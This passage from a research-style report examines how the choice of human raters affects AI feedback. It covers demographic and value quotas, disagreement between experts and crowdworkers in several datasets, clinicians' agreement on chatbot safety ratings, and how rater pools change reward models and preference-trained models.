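Nearly all survey participants wanted AI models to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed more about how important it was for a model to reflect their values, which they rated 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. These stated preferences correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for choosing particular answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain the weak link. A developer therefore can't assume that asking about someone's values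 will predict their ratings much better than asking their age.

Moral values have been better predictors of what offends people. For the *D3CODE* dataset, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, with quotas for region, gender and age. Each person rated how offensive 40 English social media comments were, and at least three people in each of eight world regions rated each comment. The participants then answered a 36-statement questionnaire about six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity.

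Davani and colleagues sorted the raters into six clusters by their answers to moral questions. The mix of clusters differed by region, so a rater's region partly predicted their moral views. The researchers also found that what people considered offensive differed substantially between regions, and concluded that individual moral values shaped these differences. A developer that uses region as a proxy for raters' moral views could instead ask about those views directly.

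The study's participants answered the moral questionnaire after rating forty comments, many of them insulting, and reading these might have affected their answers. The researchers also picked half the comments because earlier raters had tended to disagree about them, so values may matter less for ordinary text. In addition, the questionnaire measured moral outlook, which is neither a stake nor a form of expertise.

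### Whom people want to represent them

Organisers of citizens' assemblies face a similar choice of quotas. In an assembly, members of the public, chosen partly by lottery, discuss a political question and make recommendations. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) asked people in the UK which attributes they wanted assembly members to share with them.

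The study used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented profiles whose traits vary at random. Respondents saw two possible assembly members and chose the one who would better represent them, "as someone who shares a similar background, experiences, and concerns". Each profile listed gender, age group, ethnicity, disability, education, region, and whether the person lived in a city, a suburb or the countryside. Each trait normally had a 50% chance of matching the respondent's own, so people from small groups saw traits that matched theirs as often as everyone else did.

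In the first survey, 1,151 respondents chose members for a general assembly and a climate assembly. The profiles for the general assembly also listed political party, while those for the climate assembly listed concern about climate change instead. In the second survey, 576 other respondents chose members for a climate assembly from profiles that listed both party and climate concern.

To measure how much a trait matters, the researchers compared how often respondents chose profiles that differed from them on that trait with how often they chose profiles that matched. For the general assembly, women chose profiles of a different gender 12.4 percentage points less often than profiles of their own gender, and men 4.6 points less often. People aged 16 to 29 chose profiles from other age groups 20.8 points less often than profiles from their own, the largest age effect of any group.

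On average, however, no demographic trait mattered as much as politics or climate concern. Party had the largest effect in the general assembly. In the climate assembly, climate concern had the largest effect when the profiles left out party, and came second to party when they listed both. Age and region usually came next, while disability and type of area mattered little.

The researchers also tried to predict the choices of respondents whose answers they had held back. In the second survey, a simple model using only demographic traits was right 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Adding party raised this to 65.5%, and adding climate concern instead raised it to 64.6%. Adding both raised it to 68.7%, so each improved the predictions even when the model already included the other.

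The survey's wording probably didn't cause the preference for shared politics. Respondents were told in the introduction that someone with a similar background and experiences could represent them, which, if anything, encouraged them to choose by demographics. The word "concerns" in the question may have drawn some attention to climate concern, but that doesn't easily explain why party mattered more.

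These choices show whom people trust to speak for them, not who is right. Someone who wrongly believes that the climate isn't changing may well choose a representative who believes the same. In Coyne's terms, the experiment is useful for choosing raters who have authority or who supply evidence about a community's views, but not for finding people who know the facts.

Some respondents wanted more than agreement. When the second survey asked which other attributes would help, 27 people named qualities such as listening and openness, 20 named occupation or work experience, and 17 named knowledge of climate or respect for evidence. Fewer than half of respondents wrote an answer, so these counts don't measure how common such wishes are.

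### Simulated panels of forty

Kalayci and colleagues also tested whether demographic quotas balance a panel's opinions indirectly. They treated the 1,151 respondents to the first survey as the whole population and drew 250 panels of 40 people in each of four ways. The first was purely random, the second used quotas for all seven demographic traits, the third added a quota for party, and the fourth added another for climate concern. Each quota allowed one person more or fewer than the exact share. Within the quotas, an existing algorithm for citizens' assemblies kept people's chances of selection as equal as possible.

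To compare a panel with the pool, they used the total variation distance:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell}|s_\ell-u_\ell|$$

Here $s_\ell$ is the share of the panel at concern level $\ell$, and $u_\ell$ is the share of the pool at that level. In the pool, 37.8% were very concerned about climate change, 43.5% fairly concerned, 14.9% not very concerned and 3.7% not at all concerned. Suppose a panel of 40 has 19, 16, 4 and 1 people at these levels, or 47.5%, 40%, 10% and 2.5%. These shares differ from the pool's by 9.7, 3.5, 4.9 and 1.2 points, and half the sum is about 9.7 points, a distance of 0.097. The formula halves the sum because each extra person at one level means one fewer at another. The panel would have to replace about four members to match the pool.

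| How the panel was chosen | Average distance | Members to replace, out of 40 | Distance exceeded by one panel in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.094 | 3.8 | 0.172 |
| Demographic quotas | 0.095 | 3.8 | 0.185 |
| Demographic and party quotas | 0.091 | 3.6 | 0.165 |
| Demographic, party and concern quotas | 0.035 | 1.4 | 0.060 |

Demographic quotas were no better than chance at balancing climate concern, and adding party barely helped. A direct quota on climate concern cut the average distance by about 62% compared with random selection. It also prevented the worst panels, which matters because an organiser gets only one panel. Kalayci and colleagues repeated the test with panels of 20 to 80 people, stricter and looser quotas, and another method of building panels. The direct quota always did better than random selection, while the demographic and party quotas gave no consistent advantage.

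The failure of the party quota may seem surprising, because party and climate concern are clearly related. Among Green supporters in the pool, 69% were very concerned, compared with 15% of Reform UK supporters. But a quota on a stand-in removes only the variation that the stand-in explains. If it explains a share $R^2$ of the variance, the typical error falls to

$$\sqrt{1-R^2}$$

of what it was. From the survey's counts, party explains about 11% of the variance in who is very concerned, 8% in who is not very concerned, 6% in who is not at all concerned and 2% in who is fairly concerned. A perfect party quota should therefore reduce the average distance by only about 3.5%, from 0.094 to 0.091, which is almost exactly what happened in the simulation. To halve the error, a stand-in would have to explain 75% of the variance.

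This rule also shows when demographic quotas can work. Age strongly predicts who draws a state pension, so a quota for people over 70 would recruit many pensioners. It predicts much less well who injects insulin or crushes tablets for a parent, so an age quota can't replace a screening question about those tasks.

The simulation leaves out the main reason organisers use demographic quotas. Real assemblies and feedback pools depend on volunteers, and some groups volunteer more than others. If few young people sign up, an age quota corrects the shortage. The simulated random panels didn't have this problem, because everyone in the pool was equally likely to be chosen and nobody refused. So the result doesn't show that organisers can drop demographic quotas, but it does suggest that those quotas would do little to correct an excess of volunteers who worry about the climate.

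The average distance for random panels shrinks with the square root of the number of members. A truly random pool of 1,000 would have a distance of only about 0.02, so it would hardly need a quota for concern. But a larger pool doesn't correct a bias in who volunteers. The exact figures apply only to these 1,151 people, who came from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and not to the UK as a whole.

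Climate concern is also not the same as a stake in climate policy, and Kalayci and colleagues didn't test quotas for stakes or expertise. Their result supports such quotas only on the general point that a panel can't be relied on to be balanced on a trait nobody measured.

### What demographic records are still good for

Even if demographics predict views badly, a developer needs records of them to notice when it is excluding people. In D3CODE, for example, raters could answer that they didn't understand a comment. Women did so for about 5% of comments and men for about 3%. People over 50 did so slightly more often than younger people, and the rate was about 6% in North America, Western Europe and Oceania but 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. Davani and colleagues point out that researchers often discard such answers, and they removed them from their own later analyses. Discarding them removes slightly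 more of women's answers than of men's. These differences are small, and researchers could find them only because they had recorded raters' demographics.

Developers could check their other filters in the same way. If an agreement test rejects 30% of applicants over 65 and 10% of younger ones, the older applicants may be careless, or they may read the answers differently from the staff who wrote the test. Developers can't tell which from the rejection rates alone, but the gap is a reason to read some of the rejected ratings before discarding them.

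One of Kalayci and colleagues' respondents similarly doubted that ethnicity, gender or disability should decide who represented them, but still wanted the assembly to include people from these groups. Including a group in this way takes more than one seat, because its members disagree. If 60% of a group hold a view, there is a 40% chance that one randomly chosen member doesn't hold it, but only about a 1% chance that none of five do. Quotas for these seats cover groups that the developer has thought to name, whereas justified representation, a standard from voting theory, protects any large enough group of people who agree.

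Demographic quotas also make sense when the attribute itself gives raters a stake in the question or knowledge about it, as deafness does when the question is whether a word insults deaf people. Some researchers have built rater pools around a shared identity for this reason.

Keeping such records puts raters' privacy at risk. Orlikowski and colleagues found that age, gender, race and education together were often enough to single out one rater, so removing names doesn't make a published dataset anonymous. A developer can publish totals for the whole pool and share the link between profiles and ratings only with researchers who agree to protect it. Broader categories help, since fewer people can be identified from "over 50" than from "50 to 59", but they make it harder to see which people a filter has removed.

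## Different raters judging the same outputs in controlled comparisons

The most direct way to test whether the choice of raters matters is to have different kinds of raters judge the same outputs. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) did this with 25,500 comments from a defunct online platform for discussing news. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither. The raters were Americans aged 18 to 35 in three pools. One pool identified as African American, another as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment, for 382,500 ratings in all.

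### Pools built around an identity

On average, the pools hardly differed. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic, meaning rude enough to drive people out of a discussion, were 0.96 times the LGBTQ pool's and not significantly different from the African American pool's. The largest gap was over threats, where the control pool's odds of flagging a comment were 0.71 times the African American pool's. On insults, the control pool was slightly stricter than the African American pool and slightly more lenient than the LGBTQ pool.

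These averages hide disagreements in both directions. Four of the five control raters found "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but none of the five LGBTQ raters did. The reverse happened with a comment that called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour, which all five LGBTQ raters and none of the control raters found toxic. The control pool's average differed from the LGBTQ pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12% of comments, and from the African American pool's for nearly the same share. About 71% of these comments mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those on which the averages matched exactly.

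Some of this disagreement must be chance, because each group has only five raters. If a comment split people evenly between "toxic" and "not toxic" regardless of identity, two groups of five would still differ by a point or more about 11% of the time. Most comments are less contested than that, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole 12%, but it could explain a good part. The 71% doesn't settle how much is chance, since comments about race or sexuality may divide people within a pool as much as between pools. To tell, we would need to know how often two groups of five from the *same* pool differ by a point, and that baseline is missing.

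It is also unclear whether the study tests demographics or expertise. Goyal and colleagues use identity and lived experience "as a proxy for expertise", partly because activists who know the subject well are expensive and hard to recruit. But the recruiters sorted people by how they identified, not by whether they had faced abuse online. A gay man who gets threats every week and one who has never had any would both qualify for the LGBTQ pool.

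The published ratings would allow a sharper test, because every pool rated comments about both groups. If LGBTQ raters have special knowledge of abuse aimed at LGBTQ people, they should differ from the control pool mainly on those comments, and much less on comments about African Americans. If they are simply more sensitive to abuse, they should differ on both. (Even the first result could mean that people read more carefully when they are the target, which would be an effect of stakes rather than knowledge.)

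### Experts and crowdworkers comparing chatbot answers

MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six AI models, more closely reflects a developer's choice between crowdworkers and experts. Two crowdworkers and two screened domain experts judged each pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses the dataset to measure what difference the choice of rater pool makes.

Each pool had only two raters, so a split left no majority, and the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The pools gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these. They picked opposite winners on 9.2%, and on 14.4% one pool picked a winner while the other called a tie. Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum because pairs on which both pools are unanimous tend to be easier.

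Individual taste could produce a figure like the 9.2% without any difference between the pools, so expertise may not explain it. Suppose 80% of all possible raters, expert or not, prefer answer A to answer B. If we draw two raters from each pool and the raters in each pair agree with each other, the two pairs will name opposite winners about 11% of the time. MultiPref can't be used to measure how often two pairs from the same pool would disagree, because neither pool has a second pair to compare with the first. Jha's other dataset also gives reason for caution, because it shows a similar rate without a lay crowd. On 246 comparable items from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts named opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

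### Why the ranking held, and why a longer one would not

Despite these reversals, MultiPref's six models ranked in the same order whether experts or crowdworkers judged them. Reversals in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose two models meet in 1,000 comparisons and the two pools pick opposite winners in 92 of them. If the crowdworkers favour the first model in 48 of those cases and the experts favour it in the other 44, switching pools changes its win rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

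A small shift can still reorder models that are close together. Changing the pool moved the six win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. For two neighbouring models to swap, the difference between their shifts has to exceed the gap between them, and Jha estimates that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If $K$ models are evenly spaced with a gap of $g$ points, and each neighbouring pair is treated as independent, the chance that at least one pair swaps is about

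$$1-\left(1-\Phi\left(-\frac{g}{2.6}\right)\right)^{K-1}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Adding models to a leaderboard raises this chance in two ways: the gaps get smaller, and there are more of them.

| Models on the leaderboard | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | about 6% | 28% |
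| 10 | 2.2 points | about 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | about 34% | 99.97% |

The last column gives Jha's figures, which the formula reproduces closely. The exact percentages are not very reliable because they depend on a standard deviation estimated from just six models. Their direction is reliable, though, and public leaderboards often have dozens of models.

The six-model ranking was probably luckier than the table suggests. Its models were not evenly spaced, and one pair was only 0.8 points apart. Jha gives that pair alone a 38% chance of swapping, so the chance that *some* pair would swap can't have been as low as 28%. With the real gaps, the same calculation puts it at about 60%. (Jha also got 28% by resampling the comparisons, but this keeps the same raters and so answers a different question.)

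Opposite errors can cancel out in a ranking, but not in a reward model, which learns from each pair which kind of answer wins on which kind of question. If the crowd wrongly prefers the cheerful answer about crushing tablets, an opposite error on a birthday greeting won't protect the father with the slow-release tablets. Jha infers this from how reward models use their data and did not train one.

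Jha did test another item-level use of human labels, to check whether an AI model can stand in for human judges. All three AI judges agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. A developer could therefore make its AI judge look better by checking it against crowdworkers. Jha first attributed the gap to noise in the labels, but dropped that explanation because the most erratic judge had the largest gap, and noise should have had the opposite effect. The judges may have learned from crowdworkers' preferences, but nobody has shown this. The gap is also small compared with the judges' other faults. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs.

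### Two consistent groups with almost nothing in common

SummEval is a dataset of 1,600 summaries, written by 16 automatic systems from 100 news articles. Three experts with a background in summarization research and five Mechanical Turk workers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the article, as described in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026).

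Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had an AI model score the same summaries. Averaged over the four qualities, its scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' scores and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Whether the model looks like a decent judge or a useless one therefore depends on which group it is compared with.

A better AI judge would not have agreed more with the crowd. Narayanan tried six versions of the AI judge, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. Its scores' correlation with the experts' rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while their correlation with the crowd's stayed near zero. The human experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the AI judge did.

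Careless clicking doesn't explain the gap either, because each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The crowdworkers seem to have been responding to the article. The system that wrote a summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' scores but only about 1% in the crowd's, no more than expected by chance. The source article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowd's scores, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The crowdworkers may, for instance, have given high marks to every summary of a gripping story. Haldar and colleagues add that the crowd scored the four qualities almost interchangeably, while the experts distinguished between them.

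A developer can't use scores that hardly vary by system to find out which one writes the best summaries, however reliable the scores are. This is the clearest case of high agreement among raters being misleading, but it doesn't prove that the experts ranked the systems correctly.

The result also doesn't prove that hiring experts made the difference. The experts scored in two rounds and could see one another's first scores before the second, while the crowdworkers scored once and alone. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. The crowdworkers' agreement was 0.49, slightly higher than the experts' in the first round. Narayanan warns against using the result to call crowdworkers bad at the job, since a second round might have changed their scores too.

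### What lay raters miss in emotional support

For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), Chi, Ganesan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 answer nearly 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. AI judges then scored the answers for several behaviours, including endorsement, which means accepting the user's account of why something happened or who was to blame. GPT-5.6 endorsed more as a friend than it did with no role, and less as a therapist.

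Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme and 94 American adults looked for the same behaviours in a smaller set of answers. The trained raters agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of the lay raters spotted 18 of them (60%). Lay raters seldom reported endorsement where both trained raters had found none. They also rated the friend and the therapist as about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Helpfulness ratings alone would not have shown a developer that one of the two was more inclined to take the user's side.

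The 60% detection rate depends on an uncertain answer key, because the two trained raters' agreement on endorsement was only 0.40, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.64. The rate also comes from only thirty instances, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Endorsement is sometimes the right response, for example when a user's boss really did cheat them. The lay raters were also reading about strangers' troubles and had nothing at stake. Someone in the middle of a quarrel might be even slower to notice that a chatbot was taking their side, but the study didn't test this.

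Part of the problem is the question raters are asked, because even experts can prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared which of two answers clinicians preferred with how the same clinicians scored each answer for safety. In 46% of 5,162 choices, the preferred answer scored no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one. In most of these cases the two scores were equal, which is not a problem if both answers are safe. The preferred answer scored lower in only 4%. Asking clinicians which answer they prefer is therefore a poor way for a developer to learn which answer they consider safer.

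### A gap that depends on the outputs

The gap between expert and lay judgments varies, so a developer can't measure it once and correct for it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared how 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers judged short passages written by trained writers and AI models in the style of well-known authors. When the models worked from instructions and a few examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages for quality, while the general readers preferred the AI passages. The published odds ratios imply that the trained readers picked the AI passage about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%.

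Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained a model on each author's complete works. Both groups preferred the resulting AI passages, the trained readers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. The gap between the groups shrank from about 30 points to 12, although the readers' expertise hadn't changed. The trained readers seem to have been reacting to clichés and other marks of machine writing, many of which the model's extra training removed. So a developer that finds no difference between nurses' and generalists' ratings of this year's chatbot answers can't assume the same will be true next year.

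### Three psychiatrists, three standards

Experts may disagree with each other, but all these comparisons treat them as a group with one opinion. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. After spending 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences, the psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as correctness, empathy and how clearly the chatbot explained its limits.

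Inter-rater reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the factor. It was measured by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. For all factors together it was 0.27, so almost three-quarters of the variance came from differences between raters and from noise. Raters disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about those on attention-deficit disorder. The difference in disagreement between the suicide and attention-deficit cases was a modest 0.14 of a point.

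In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone and was fairly content if it couldn't. Expert B worried that a safe but cold response would make the person close the chat and never try again. Expert C cared most about cultural context and set the strictest standards.

The experts disagreed most over how a chatbot should explain its limits. Expert C gave a high score only if the chatbot expressly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if it didn't claim to be a therapist and suggested professional help. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while A's average was 3.8. They disagreed about what a chatbot owes its users; neither had misread the instructions. Jafari and colleagues point out that an average of their scores would match neither view.

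Some of this disagreement is about strictness rather than which response is better. For explaining its limits, C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses and to 96% of those A gave a 4. The second figure would have been nearly as high if C's scores had been unrelated to A's. The reliability measure counts such differences in strictness as disagreement. A developer could avoid this by asking the psychiatrists to choose between two responses, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same response. On this factor, however, C would have called most pairs a tie.

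The study has other limits. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody knows how closely they would have agreed with their own ratings a month later. Only one person held each philosophy, so the interviews can't separate the effect of the philosophy from that of the person's temperament.

People's accounts of their own standards can also be incomplete. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), Lin, Hirota and colleagues tried to make an AI model imitate nine experts' scores for business proposals. They edited the model using each expert's professional background, then tried adding the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine. The editing method may be partly to blame, but the experts also wrote their criteria after scoring, just as the psychiatrists explained their ratings afterwards, and may have made intuitive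 judgements sound more systematic than they were.

Psychiatrists also disagree when diagnosing patients. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the standard American diagnostic manual in which clinicians' agreement ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis. Those clinicians could examine the patient, whereas the raters in the chatbot study had only a single message and a reply.

### How other clinicians managed to agree

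Clinicians can agree much better than this, even about suicide. The mental-health company Spring Health made VERA-MH, a safety test for chatbots. To check the test, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and AI-played users, many of whom showed signs of suicide risk, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.15 for the three psychiatrists.

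The clinicians used a form with 30 items, most of which named a particular behaviour, such as asking directly about suicidal thoughts when there were signs of risk, or giving a specific crisis service. Two people can agree much more easily on whether a chatbot mentioned a crisis line than on how empathetic it was from 1 to 5. The form also settled in advance the issue that divided Experts A and C, by classing a chatbot's failure to remind the user that it was an AI as "suboptimal" but low in potential for harm. A clinician who thought the omission dangerous could still follow the form, so the 0.77 shows that the clinicians applied the rules consistently but doesn't show that they would have written the same ones.

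| | Psychiatrists | VERA-MH |
|---|---|---|
| What they rated | Single responses | Whole conversations |
| How they rated | Eight scales from 1 to 5 | 30 items, mostly named behaviours |
| Where the raters came from | Different specialties and outlooks, by design | One company |
| Agreement (alpha) | 0.15 | 0.77 |

The raters differed as much as the forms did. Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different outlooks. All six VERA-MH clinicians worked for Spring Health, which also employed the researchers, and they received training beforehand and feedback after every 30 conversations. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared workplace culture may have raised the clinicians' agreement. Having the three psychiatrists use the VERA-MH form would be an inexpensive experiment to help separate the two explanations. If their agreement rose to about 0.7, the form would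 explain most of the difference in agreement between the studies.

Even the VERA-MH clinicians sometimes gave opposite ratings. When two of them disagreed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other, which occurred in roughly one of every 21 comparisons between two clinicians. The form partly explains this, because a single harmful behaviour put the whole category in the worst class. If only one of two clinicians noticed a missing crisis number, their ratings could end up at opposite ends of the scale.

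### From disagreement to error

These comparisons don't show which raters were right, because they checked ratings only against other people's ratings. Agreement within a group doesn't show this either. SummEval's crowdworkers agreed with one another, and so did its experts, but the two groups differed in their judgments. Raters who reach the same verdict may also have different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a clinician's and an AI judge's reasoning fully matched in only 24.6% of the cases where both found a medical answer incomplete.

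Seed questions, which have known answers, can settle a dispute about slow-release coatings. They can't settle whether a reply to a suicidal person was a good one, since that depends on what the person does over the following weeks or years. Professional standing isn't a substitute for that evidence. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide were only marginally better than chance. (A clinician who can't predict suicide may still know how to talk to a suicidal person, but that also needs evidence.)

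A better comparison would include some seed questions and give both pools the same instructions and number of rounds. It would have at least four raters per pool, so that researchers could compare two pairs from the same pool before crediting any difference to expertise. To separate identity from experience, it would recruit people who share an identity but have had different experiences.

Until someone runs such a study, disagreement is most useful for showing a developer where to look. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, keeping their ratings separate instead of averaging them, and sending the most disputed cases for human review. This takes little effort if the developer has kept each rater's answers. Jha had to abandon two other datasets, one because it contained only combined scores with no record of who gave them, and the other because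 no two people had rated the same item.

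## What a change of raters does to a trained reward model

Two pools of raters can disagree about many answers and still produce similar models, because training combines thousands of ratings into one set of scores. To find out whether the pool matters, a developer has to train models that differ only in whose ratings they learned from.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, came close to doing this. They recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany, and showed them chatbot answers to prompts about gender. The answers came from a model without safety filters, and the researchers sometimes told it to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. Each participant rated five answers on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness (recognising the user's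 feelings), sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, from about three people per answer.

### Training on one group at a time

The groups rated the answers somewhat differently. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, so if half of women called an answer toxic, about 45% of men would. For emotional awareness, conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating were 27% higher than liberals', and Black participants' odds were 44% higher than white participants'.

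The researchers then trained seven open models by direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. DPO adjusts the language model itself to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. It still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but an answer's score is the natural logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original model. An answer that has become twice as likely scores 0.69.

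For each comparison, Ali and colleagues took equal numbers of ratings from two groups, trained a separate model on each set, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings produced emotionally aware answers 4.9 percentage points more often than training on conservatives', and training on white participants' ratings produced them 4.6 points more often than training on Black participants'. The groups' models differed only in the quality they were trained on. For instance, models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness.

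GPT-4o-mini's standards determine whether these differences count as improvements. Two human experts checked 50 of the scored responses and agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 85% of the time, but the groups who gave the ratings didn't judge the finished models. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might have seemed more emotionally aware to Black users.

It is also uncertain how much of the difference comes from the groups. Black participants gave higher marks for emotional awareness, but that can't explain why their models scored lower, since raising every mark by one step doesn't change which of two answers is preferred. Chance might explain part of the difference. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of each quality, so the white participants' training set was no larger. If the researchers drew that set at random, only about a third of the answers in one set would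 also appear in the other. Training seven models on the same two sets doesn't solve this, because the same chance differences between the sets affect all seven.

Training two models on random halves of a single group would be a useful check, but Ali and colleagues don't report doing this. If those models also differed by 4 or 5 points, ethnicity would not be needed to explain the result. Their comparison of women and men is more reliable because it has up to 2,550 ratings from each group.

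### Majority votes among three people

The study also varied how it recorded, combined and trained on ratings. These choices changed toxicity more than replacing women's ratings with men's did.

| Change | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| A five-point scale instead of a two-point one | 0.044 |
| Every rating kept, instead of the majority's | 0.084 |
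| DPO instead of GRPO, a method that turns each rating into a reward | 0.139 |

(The models in the last row learned from toxicity and emotional awareness ratings together.)

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models, and majority voting reduced it by 0.158. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is meaningful and that developers should not treat it as noise.

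Their other results suggest a narrower conclusion. With about three raters and five possible ratings, there is often no majority. If three people choose 1, 2 and 4, the study's rule picks one of those ratings at random. This helps explain why majority voting did barely better than using a single person's rating, which cut toxicity by 0.146. Keeping every rating also gave the models about three times as many ratings to learn from, and the researchers don't report matching the sizes of the training sets.

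Averaging is a fairer comparison, because it also leaves one rating per answer. It cut toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping everything. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using all three opinions rather than from keeping them separate. Training only on answers that everyone rated identically cut toxicity by 0.039, but raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, so only about 260 remained.

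None of this shows that training preserved a minority's views. A model can become less toxic on average and still have the particular problem that one dissenting rater noticed.

### What a reward model remembers about its raters

A reward model can also learn things about a dataset that have little to do with anyone's judgement. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for this in PRISM and in the balanced English part of Community Alignment. They trained the same small reward model 25 times on each dataset, leaving out different users each time, so that every pair of answers was in the training data for 20 runs and left out of 5. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that the models trained on it gave to the user's choice, minus the average for the models that weren't trained on it. If these averages were 90% and 60%, the score would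 be 0.3.

The researchers then estimated which features of the answers and users went with high scores. In PRISM, facts about the user mattered only modestly, and it mattered much more which of the 21 language models had written the answers. In Community Alignment, facts about the user ranked second, mostly because of people with no more than a secondary education. The reward models predicted these people's choices much worse when they hadn't trained on those particular individuals.

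These raters didn't differ from the others in their English or in the topics they discussed. But nearly all of them came from a second wave of recruitment, meant to bring in more people with less education, so the analysis can't separate the effect of education from that of the wave. A developer who adds ratings from 200 pharmacists to a finished dataset would have the same problem, but could avoid it by recruiting pharmacists and generalists at the same time and giving them the same instructions.

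Only about a fifth of users were left out each time, so the reward models had also trained on many other less educated raters. Evidently, this didn't teach the models to predict the choices of the ones left out. A few nurses may likewise be a poor guide to what other nurses would choose.

Shortcuts in a reward model could cause more trouble when the raters are experts. On pairs they hadn't trained on, the reward models tended to give higher scores to longer, more complex answers and to those that complied with the user's request. They learned exceptions, such as a user preferring a refusal, mainly for the pairs they had seen. A pharmacist who prefers a brief refusal to a long, friendly and dangerous answer supplies such an exception. The reward model may learn to score the refusal higher for that prompt and still score the friendly answer higher when somebody asks about another drug.

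Recording how strongly a rater prefers one answer might not fix this. In PRISM, the reward models did better on training pairs when the user had scored the two answers far apart. On new pairs, the gap made little difference except at the extremes.

Verhoeven and colleagues stress that they found associations, not causes. Leaving each pair out only five times also makes the scores noisy, although a smaller version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

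### HelpSteer3 and its specialists

NVIDIA chose raters by subject for a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The more than 6,400 raters were in 77 countries and regions. Those rating science and mathematics (STEM) prompts needed a relevant degree, those rating code needed experience as software engineers, and those rating prompts in other languages had to be fluent in them. Three to five people judged each pair independently and briefly explained their choice.

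NVIDIA trained a separate reward model on each part of the data. It tested the models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, where a model must tell better answers from worse ones, often by spotting an error.

| Ratings used | Comparisons | Requirement | Supplier of raters | Source of prompts | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | No specialist requirement | Scale AI | WildChat | 77.1% | 69.7% |
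| STEM | 4,918 | Relevant degree | Scale AI | WildChat | 78.4% | 68.9% |
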